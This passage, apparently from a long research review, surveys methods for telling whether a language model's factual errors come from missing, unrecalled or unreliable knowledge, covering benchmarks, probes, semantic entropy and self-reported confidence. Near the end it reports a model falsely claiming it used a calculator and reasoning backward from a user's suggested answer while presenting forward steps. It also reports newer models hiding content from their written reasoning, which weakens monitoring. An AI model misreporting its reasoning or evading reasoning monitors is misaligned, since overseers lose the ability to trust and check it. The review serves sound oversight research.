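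The model answers every question $q$ eight times, and a second model grades the answers. If $c_q$ answers are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

Answers that the grader can't call right or wrong don't count. With $\mathcal{E}_f$ for the two passage tasks about fact $f$ and $Q_f$ for the four questions, the definitions are:

- Encoded: $\exists q \in \mathcal{E}_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$. The model is usually right on at least one passage task.
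- Known: $\forall q \in Q_f:\ g(q) > 0.5$. The model is usually right on all four questions.

The passage tasks always run without thinking (written-out reasoning), which makes it harder for the model to work out the answer from other facts. The four questions run both with and without thinking.

### One fact, five profiles

The two definitions sort facts into five profiles. The invented scores below show how the Paterson fact could fit each one. Each score is the number of correct answers out of eight, given for the better of the two passage tasks and for the worst of the four questions.

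| Better passage task | Worst question, thinking off | Worst question, thinking on | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Encoding failure |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | Recall failure |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Direct recall |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | Recall with thinking |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | Inference without encoding |

In the first row, the model can't name Paterson even when given the passage up to his name, so the researchers infer that it never stored the fact. In the last row, the model may have worked out the answer or guessed it, or the passage tasks may have missed a fact that it had stored. A sixth combination, in which the model fails the passage tasks but knows the fact without thinking, made up less than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers attribute it to noise.

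"Recall failure" here covers only facts that the model can't recall even with thinking. A model that needs thinking to produce Paterson's name has also failed to recall it in the ordinary sense. The label can also apply to a fact that a user would never see the model get wrong. For example, it applies if the model always names the bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist.

### How much the models had stored

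Calderon and colleagues collected about 4.5 million answers from 13 OpenAI and Google models. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of these models.

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
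| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

By this test, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall roughly 25% to 33% of all facts. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall without it, and at most about 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. The study included no Claude models and nothing newer than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so it doesn't cover current leading models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

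Popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3% of those from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed pages. Thinking narrowed this recall gap from 21 percentage points to about 12.

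Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model needs one success in two tasks to count as having stored a fact, but four in four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each of the six tasks. It would appear to have stored 96% of the facts ($1 - 0.2^2$) but to know only 41% ($0.8^4$), even though the tasks are equally hard. Real results are correlated across tasks, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. Of the facts that GPT-5 had stored, it passed both direct questions on 83%, both reversed questions on 74%, and all four on about 65%. Someone who asks GPT-5 a single direct question about a fact it has stored should therefore see it fail at most 17% of the time, not about 35%.

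In 104 comparisons between the Wikipedia-like and natural versions of the questions, the researchers found no significant effect of wording. This is consistent with the finding that paraphrases can correct individual errors, since the averages can still match if each wording helps the model recall some facts and hinders its recall of others.

### Reversed questions

Nearly all the models recalled less when the question was reversed. Berglund, Tong and colleagues named this pattern in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They trained GPT-3 on statements about invented people, such as that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". When the training text put the description first, the model could give the right name for a description 97% of the time, but it could almost never give the right description for a name. When the training text put the name first and the question gave the description, the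 model assigned the correct name no more probability than a random one. The same pattern appears with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time.

If the right name is no more probable than a random one, the reversed fact seems to be missing, not just hard to recall. But Calderon and colleagues conclude from multiple-choice tests that the models have stored the link in both directions and fail only to recall it. When the models could choose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

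A model could also produce these results without having stored the fact in reverse. If the options for Paterson's band include Love and Money, the model can start from each band and check who played bass in it, which uses only the direction it learned.

Experiments on smaller models suggest that models store a fact and its reverse separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026), Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words in a sentence and making the model fill them in. The improvement vanished if training never required the model to predict the name that answers the reversed question. Even in models that had overcome the curse, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. The researchers found no simple linear relation between the two, although a more complicated one could exist. *Memorization, Emergence,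 and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) likewise attributes the curse to the order of the training text. In its controlled tests, models did about equally well in both directions once the training data included both orders.

If a model stores each direction as a separate entry, one that can name a band's bassist but can't name the band when given the bassist may have stored only the first. This is a recall failure if "the fact" means the link between band and bassist, and missing knowledge if it means a single direction of that link. Either way, the overseer can give the model a few candidate bands and ask who played bass in each.

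### Why thinking helps

The WikiProfile questions need no chain of deductions, so it isn't obvious why thinking should help. Thinking made models trained for it more consistently correct, so it must do more than make their answers more varied, which would only give them more chances to hit the right one. The Gemma 3 models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, generally got at least one correct answer on more questions but were consistently correct on fewer.

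In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues found two ways in which thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. The first is extra computation. They replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, but accuracy fell again when the filler was very long.

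The second is that related facts help the model find the answer. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had recalled while thinking, removed any that gave the answer away, and gave the rest back to the model with thinking switched off. This worked better than filler of similar length. For example, the model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given a list of the first nine.

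The model can also invent these related facts. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71% and 32%. Hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Thinking can therefore recover a stored fact or lead the model to a new false answer.

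A wrong answer after thinking doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, either. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that the models' default reasoning isn't their best for recalling facts.

### What further training brings out

Training can also make stored facts easier to recall. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models by rewarding correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on different facts with thinking off. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

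The researchers also sampled each model 128 times per question before training. If 9 to 16 of the samples were correct, training corrected the model's usual answer about half the time. If none was correct, training still corrected it 6% to 13% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had already stored some of those facts. Some of the corrections could also be lucky guesses, since training may teach a model to guess better. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, training did not meaningfully improve the results.

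Further training seems to make facts harder to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, a model's TriviaQA score fell from 65% to 44% after it was specialised for one subject, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. Exact-match grading rejects many correct answers because of their format, so the real loss of recall is probably smaller.

### Looking for the answer in hidden states

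Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for stored facts inside the model in *Inside-Out* (2025). They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ to question $q$, and let $S$ be some way of scoring answers. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in the right order:

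$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

The researchers compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to produce an answer, or to output "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe that reads the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

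They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it hadn't come up. The probe's average $K$ was 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external score's. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct. Yet on 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings must be luck, particularly where the model gave few distinct wrong answers.

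One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Ranking by probability put three of the eight pairs in the right order, while the probe got all eight right. The model may have stored the fact but answered wrongly because it confused the bus with the engine, which would make this a misreading as well. The probe might also have favoured "Volvo" only because the word appears in the question.

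### What each method counts as stored

In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), Sok, Yeom and colleagues gave 16 open models a much smaller hint than a whole passage. They started the model's reply with the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. When the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors.

The hint can also let a model that knows nothing about the 1900 Olympics guess "Paris" from the letter P. To check for this, Sok and colleagues took questions where the correct first token wasn't among the model's own leading candidates. They paired questions that had the same type of answer, and tried each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's. They matched the two tokens for how probable the model found them. The four models in this test continued the correct token more confidently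 in 60% to 67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The hint therefore draws on stored knowledge to some extent, but the difference is far too small to diagnose a single answer.

Multiple-choice tests are simpler to run, but guessing affects their results more. According to *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that failed to recall a fact still chose the correct answer 37.8% of the time. If each question had four options, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. After correcting for this, the models would have recognised the answer in only about 17% of the cases where they failed to recall it.

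| Method | Sign that the model has stored the fact | Why it may find too many |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage (Calderon and colleagues) | The model usually completes the passage correctly | The passage narrows down the answer |
| Ranking by probe (*Inside-Out*) | The correct answer scores above every wrong candidate | The probe may pick up something other than the fact |
| First token (Sok and colleagues) | The model completes the answer | The token gives away part of the answer |
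| Multiple choice | The model picks the right option | The model can guess or rule out the others |

These signs can conflict. For example, a model that learned about Paterson from a magazine might fail to complete the Wikipedia passage even though a probe ranks his name first. Calderon and colleagues suggest that much hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would recall in the right context. Their study can't confirm this because it didn't use the models or questions from *Inside-Out*.

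### Could the passage give the answer away?

Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the passage. By their test, Gemma 3 1B had stored only 14% of the facts, which suggests that a small model can rarely guess the answer from the passage. A stronger model is better at guessing, though, and the researchers don't report how often one guesses correctly without having stored the fact.

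The earlier formula for lucky guesses on a multiple-choice test can also estimate the possible error here. By the passage test, GPT-5 had stored about 95% of the facts. Even if it could guess half of the facts it hadn't stored, the true share would be about 91%, so the main finding would still hold. For Gemma 3 27B, the same guessing rate would reduce the share from 76% to 53%, and many of its apparent recall failures would really be missing knowledge. Researchers could measure the guessing rate with passages about invented bands or events after the training cutoff, where any correct completion has to be a guess or an inference.

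The choice of facts limits the result more than guessing does. The researchers chose Wikipedia because developers probably prioritize it in training, and even the rarest facts in the benchmark come from pages that some people read. A model that has stored 98% of the facts in WikiProfile may still lack a company's internal records or a local news story that appeared once.

The benchmark also leaves out facts that change over time, so it doesn't measure stale answers. A model could have stored every fact in it and still name a former chair when asked who chairs a company today. The passage method can still help when the question specifies a date. If a model names the wrong chair for 2022, an overseer can take an article from that year, cut it off just before the chair's name, and see whether the model continues with the right one. The test doesn't help with a chair who took over after the training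 cutoff.

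## What sampled answers, stated confidence and written reasoning reveal

Re-asking a question and completing a source passage both require a reference answer. An overseer who has only the model's output can still examine the variation among its answers, its stated confidence, and its written reasoning.

### Measuring how much answers vary

A model that makes up a name may well make up a different one next time. Counting distinct replies would exaggerate the variation, though, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore count meanings. Their measure, semantic entropy, takes three steps:

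1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, changing only the random seed. They used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers go together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is higher when the answers are spread over more meanings.

If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ has meaning $c$, then

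$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x)$$

An overseer with access to token probabilities can estimate $P(c \mid x)$ by adding up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Without that access, the share of sampled answers in each group works about as well.

Suppose a model answers a question about a company's chair ten times. It names D five times, F three times and G twice, and none of them ever held the post. The semantic entropy is

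$$-(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. Ten different names would give an entropy of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, the highest possible for ten answers. Ten identical answers give 0, even if they are all wrong.

Llama 2 Chat 70B, for example, gave a different function each time it was asked about STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids. It described the protein as a regulator of a growth pathway, of the cell's internal skeleton and of genetic recombination. The grouping step can also cause the method to flag a correct answer. The same model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, and the method flagged the correct answer because it treated the two dates as having different meanings.

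Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. It distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. To adapt it to longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split the text into 150 claims, and wrote questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. Claims with inconsistent answers were more likely to be false, and checking for inconsistency worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

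These scores measure how well the method finds errors, not how well it diagnoses their causes. The test questions came without labels for the cause of each error, so the 0.79 covers consistent errors as well as arbitrary ones. Farquhar and colleagues consider it a lower bound on how well the method detects arbitrary errors. They also withheld the source passages that came with some of the questions to provoke such errors. A model working from supplied documents may therefore make fewer of them.

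### What the spread leaves out

Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, so it misses any error that the model repeats. A model scores 0 if it names B as the current chair ten times because B held the post when its training data ended. A model that learned from a misprinted directory that D is the chair also scores 0, as does a model that gives the right answer every time.

An invented answer can be stable too. If the model assigns one name a much higher probability than any other, that name may come up in every sample. Ten samples can also miss real variation. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time will give it in all ten samples about a third of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$).

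A high score also doesn't always mean that the model made something up. A model that has stored both A and B as past chairs, but is unsure of the dates, might answer a question about 2022 with B seven times and A three times. The semantic entropy of those answers is 0.61 nats, even though the model has stored the right answer, B, and usually gives it. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. That fits the protein example, but in the re-asking experiments, many errors were on questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly. High entropy shows that the answer is unsettled, but the overseer still has to find out why.

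### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also give a wrong answer with high certainty even when it is able to give the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, following the WACK procedure with two altered prompts: the Alice-Bob story and a new one in which a child asks for help with a school project.

The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two likeliest first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they counted an answer as certain if it was above a threshold, chosen to minimize the total number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to set the threshold, which made it stricter than the natural mix would have. Even so, 10% to 40% of the errors were above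 it.

That is a share of errors, not of all answers. In the earlier tests, mild prompts of this sort caused errors on roughly 4% to 14% of the questions a model could answer. If those rates carry over, a model would make confident errors on 0.4% to 6% of such questions.

Training a model to follow instructions made it more certain of its errors. About 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was at least as certain of its errors as the smaller 9B version.

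Simhi and colleagues also checked whether the confident errors were just noise by comparing the questions that produced them under the child prompt and under the Alice-Bob prompt. Of all the questions in either set, 7% to 36% were in both, compared with 2% to 13% for random sets of errors of the same size. Some questions are therefore prone to confident errors, but most of the questions in the two sets produced one under only one prompt.

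An overseer who resamples only the altered prompt may see the same wrong answer every time. Asking the question neutrally would expose the error, because the model answered all of these questions correctly under a neutral prompt. Rewording won't expose a stale answer or a learned falsehood that the model gives under every wording, and Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded such errors.

### Splitting uncertainty by source

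Answers can also vary because the question has more than one right answer. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, give the example of asking who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over, so a well-informed model could give either name. Researchers call this uncertainty aleatoric, meaning that no amount of learning would remove it, and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty, which better knowledge would remove.

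To separate the two, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a language model write several clarifications of each question. They added each clarification $C$ to the question $X$ and sampled answers $Y$. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

$$H(Y \mid X) = I(Y; C \mid X) + \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[H(Y \mid X, C)\right]$$

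The term $I(Y; C \mid X)$ measures how much the answers depend on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues treat it as the uncertainty due to ambiguity. The other term is the average uncertainty that remains after the question is clarified.

Suppose "the company" could mean either of two firms. If the model always names B for one firm and E for the other, the total entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, and all of it comes from ambiguity. If the model instead names B half the time and E half the time, whichever firm the clarification specifies, the total is still 0.69 nats, but none of it comes from ambiguity.

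Hou and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 on 200 questions that human annotators had marked as ambiguous or clear. The ambiguity term distinguished the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72. Ordinary semantic entropy and asking the model whether the question was ambiguous both scored 0.55, barely better than guessing. When the clarifications came from the human annotations, the ambiguity term's AUROC rose to 0.90. The main obstacle is therefore finding the right clarifications, which can be hard when only someone who has looked the subject up would notice the ambiguity.

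Nan and colleagues leave the question unchanged and sample ten answers. They keep only questions whose answers vary a lot, then have a second model attribute the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both. In the Canadian example, the answers mention July, so the second model can detect that they rely on different readings of "in 1920".

No reference labels exist for this task, so Nan and colleagues tested the diagnoses indirectly. If ambiguity is the cause, clarifying the question should make the answers agree more. For Llama 3 8B, clarification reduced uncertainty by 37% on questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% on those labelled as knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5, the reductions were 42% and 30%. Uncertainty fell more on the ambiguous questions, as expected, but the difference was modest. Either many of the labels are wrong, or clarifying a question also helps a model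 recall the answer.

The second model also describes the missing knowledge. Nan and colleagues used that description to search the web, then added the results to the question. On difficult physics questions, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30% to 72%, while Llama 3 8B's rose only from 28% to 35%. A relevant passage might have helped even if the diagnosis was wrong, so the gain doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. Of 40 questions the researchers examined by hand, the model still got 23 wrong after the search, mostly because of faulty logic or calculation. The method also skips questions on which all ten answers agree, so it can't diagnose stale answers.

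### Whether disagreement between paraphrases shows ambiguity

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, divide uncertainty into three parts. For each one they vary a single thing, hold the rest fixed, and calculate the semantic entropy of five answers:

- Input ambiguity: the model answers five paraphrases of the question.
- Knowledge gaps: five slightly different copies of the model answer the same question.
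- Decoding randomness: the model answers the same question five times with different random seeds.

The table shows how well each part predicted wrong answers to trivia questions and grade-school maths problems, as AUROC.

| Questions | Model | Input ambiguity | Knowledge gaps | Decoding randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
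| GSM8K (maths) | Llama 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (maths) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The knowledge measure predicted trivia errors no better than chance, although trivia is where gaps in knowledge should matter most. This may be because Taparia and colleagues made all five copies by briefly training the same model on the same data, with different random seeds. Copies that similar probably agree on most questions, and they share whatever gaps the original model had. If none of them has stored C, they may all name B. Making the copies also requires access to the model's weights, so an overseer who sees only the output can't use this measure.

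The other two measures did predict trivia errors. When both were low, 17% of answers were wrong, compared with 83% when both were high. On the maths problems, Gemma's figures fell well below 0.5, so its wrong answers tended to vary less than its right ones. Taparia and colleagues describe one test of whether an answer is correct in the main text and another in the appendix, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

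A measure can predict errors without identifying their cause, and the label "input ambiguity" is doubtful. One of the paper's examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. Paraphrases of the question produced different answers, with an entropy of 0.72, but the question gives an exact date, so it is hard to see what needs clarifying. Weak recall seems a more likely cause. Kim and colleagues interpret similar behaviour as a sign that the model holds the fact, provided at least one answer is correct.

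Paraphrases are also a poor test for ambiguity in principle. A good paraphrase preserves the question's meaning, including any ambiguity, so a model could read all five the same way. Clarifications are more informative because they remove the ambiguity. The following table shows the expected result of each test when only one cause is present.

| Cause | Same question, new seeds | Paraphrases | After each clarification |
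|---|---|---|---|
| The question could mean two firms | One or both firms' chairs | One or both firms' chairs | The right chair for each firm |
| The model recalls B unreliably | B and other names | B and other names | B and other names |
| The model invents a name | Usually several names | Usually several names | Usually several names |
| The answer is stale | B | B | B |

Without a reference answer, unreliable recall and invention look much the same in every column. Once the overseer has a list of past chairs, a name that appears on it suggests recall, but the overseer can't rule out guessing until the name has come up more often than expected by chance.

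### Asking the model how sure it is

A cheaper approach is to ask the model to assess itself. In 2022, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced two scores for this. P(IK), short for "I know", is an estimate made before the model answers. It is the probability that the model will answer the question correctly:

$$P(\text{IK}) = P(\text{the model's answer will be correct} \mid \text{question})$$

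The researchers trained the model to predict this from questions with known answers. P(True) comes after the answer. The model sees the question and a proposed answer, and has to choose between "True" and "False":

$$P(\text{True}) = P(\text{the model chooses "True"} \mid \text{question, proposed answer})$$

P(IK) estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, while P(True) estimates whether one particular answer is correct. Suppose a model has a P(IK) of 0.8 for "Who chaired the company in 2022?" but answers with person A, at a P(True) of only 0.2. This would suggest that the model has stored the right name but failed to recall it. A low P(IK) would point to missing knowledge. An outdated answer would probably come with high scores on both. These interpretations are plausible, but only a test on errors with known causes could confirm them.

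Both ideas have had mixed results as detectors of wrong answers. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. P(True) seemed to improve as models got larger, so the gap may be smaller for current models. A classifier inspired by P(IK), which took the model's final hidden state as input, scored 0.69 and did worse when the test questions differed from those in its training data.

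Users can also ask for a percentage. The table compares this stated confidence with the spread of ten sampled answers, again as AUROC.

| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Spread of answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | Hou and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.75 | Nan and colleagues |
| Natural Questions | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.69 | Nan and colleagues |
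| GSM8K (maths) | GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.88 | Hou and colleagues |
| GSM8K (maths) | Llama 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.89 | Nan and colleagues |
| GSM8K (maths) | GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.82 | Nan and colleagues |

Sampling works clearly better than stated confidence on maths. On factual questions the results conflict, and with only 200 questions in each test, the smaller differences could be due to chance. Stated confidence was also badly calibrated. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 46 percentage points. The difference was 14 points when Nan and colleagues instead measured confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer.

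All of these models are at least two years old. *TRAPSBench* (2026) tested newer models with questions about videos, including some that the video can't answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on more of the unanswerable questions when it could think before answering, an increase of 4 to 13 percentage points. Giving Gemini 3.1 Pro less room to think barely changed its calibration. The benchmark tests whether a model recognises that a video lacks the necessary evidence, which may not predict whether it recognises a gap in its own knowledge.

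### Spontaneous and provoked confabulation

Answers also differ in style. A model can give only a wrong name, or add invented dates and events. *The Character of Confabulation* uses a distinction that the clinician Kopelman drew in 1987 from patients with Korsakoff syndrome and Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations are confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones are shorter wrong answers to a direct question.

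The paper uses three measurements as proxies for the clinical signs. Entropy over the model's next-token probabilities represents how confidently it delivers an answer, and an elaboration ratio represents how much of a story it builds around that answer. The gap between the model's reported and actual confidence represents a failure of self-monitoring. Together, the measurements sort responses into six categories, which agreed fairly well with the hand labels on 50 examples (a kappa of 0.71).

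The test used 200 responses to TriviaQA questions from a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. With reasoning switched off, the model refused 69% of the questions and answered 3% correctly. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and got 17% right, but 66% of its responses counted as confabulations (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked). The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model had stopped declining to answer without losing any knowledge.

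*TRAPSBench* found the opposite for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which abstained more often when it could think. Results from a single small model are therefore weak evidence of how reasoning affects language models in general. The clinical labels also fit language models imperfectly. Every answer in the test responded to a direct question, so "spontaneous" can describe only the answer's style.

The style of a wrong answer is little help in working out what the model has stored. An elaborate wrong answer about a company could be an invention, a stale fact with details that were correct at the time, or a correct description of a different company. Style does help an overseer judge how convincing the error is likely to look to a reader, which affects how much harm it can do.

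### Written reasoning as evidence of the cause

A model's written reasoning can look like a record of how it reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared this kind of text with the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each of a model's learned features contributed to a particular output token.

One problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph of its internal processing showed no sign of a real calculation, so the model was probably guessing. These graphs capture only part of what happens inside a model, so the model may have done a calculation that the graph missed.

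In another version, the prompt added that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The last step of the problem was to multiply the cosine by 5. The graph indicated that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, but its written steps were laid out as if it had calculated the cosine first. On an easier problem, which required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the graph.

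The researchers confirmed the difference by changing the answer that the user suggested, a test that needs no access to the model's internals. The model's reasoning arrived at whatever answer the prompt suggested on the cosine problem, but reached the correct answer every time on the square root problem. An overseer could do the same with a factual question by mentioning that a colleague thinks the chair is D, and then asking again with F. If the model gives reasons for each name, those reasons don't explain its answer.

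Written reasoning can still help with diagnosis if the overseer treats it as a set of claims to check. If the user asks about a paint manufacturer and the model writes that the company is a shipping firm before naming E as its chair, that is strong evidence of a misreading, whether or not the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Such checks seem worthwhile because Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were less often correct when the reasoning contained an invented fact. To test whether a claim affected the answer, the overseer can remove it from the reasoning and have the model continue from there, if the system allows this.

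Such clues may become scarcer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems without writing out any working, including problems that would take a strong competition-level student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested could manage only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

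Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use. The maths result doesn't measure factual recall, but it means that a newer model can do a lot of work without writing it down. If such a model gives a wrong name after a line or two of reasoning, the overseer can't conclude that it guessed.

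## Internal signals that a model recognises what it is asked about

Before a model starts its answer, its hidden states often show whether it recognises the subject of the question. Researchers call this knowledge awareness. It helps identify the cause of an error, because a model that never encountered a company in training can't have stored who chairs it.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

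Much of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a hidden state $h$ into many learned features. Each feature, or latent, has a direction $d_j$ and an activation $a_j(h)$, and most activations are zero at any one time:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j(h)\,d_j$$

The constant $b$ is the same for every input. Training does not specify what the autoencoder's latents should represent, so researchers have to work that out from the text that activates them.

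In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for latents that respond to familiarity. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had Gemma 2 2B and 9B fill in facts about each one. They labelled an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that lucky guesses and failed recall will make some labels wrong. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) builds on these latents to remove knowledge from models, but uses made-up names such as Jaime Vasquez as its unknown entities.

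Ferrando and colleagues then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name. They scored latent $j$ in layer $l$ by the difference in how often it fired:

$$s^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j} - f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}$$

Here $f^{\text{unknown}}_{l,j}$ is the share of unknown entities on which the latent is active, and $f^{\text{known}}_{l,j}$ is the same share for known entities. Swapping the two terms gives the score for detecting known entities. A latent active on 80% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones would score 0.75, while one active on every entity would score 0.

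A latent with a high score might respond only to obscure basketball players. To find more general ones, the researchers calculated the score separately for each entity type $t$ and ranked latents by their worst result:

$$\text{unknown-entity latent} = \underset{l,j}{\arg\max}\ \min_{t}\ s^{\text{unknown},t}_{l,j}$$

Under this rule, a latent that scores 0.9 on players and 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on everything. The researchers also excluded latents active on more than 2% of random tokens.

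The top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 2B fires on a made-up player, Wilson Brown, a made-up film, "20 Angry Men", and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The known-entity latent fires on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent also fires on "Michael Joordan", so adding one letter to a famous name can be enough to activate it.

The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity latents less often. The signal can therefore detect some gaps in knowledge caused by the cutoff, but only when the subject itself is new. For example, a company founded last year should look unfamiliar to the model, but an old company that appointed C last year should not.

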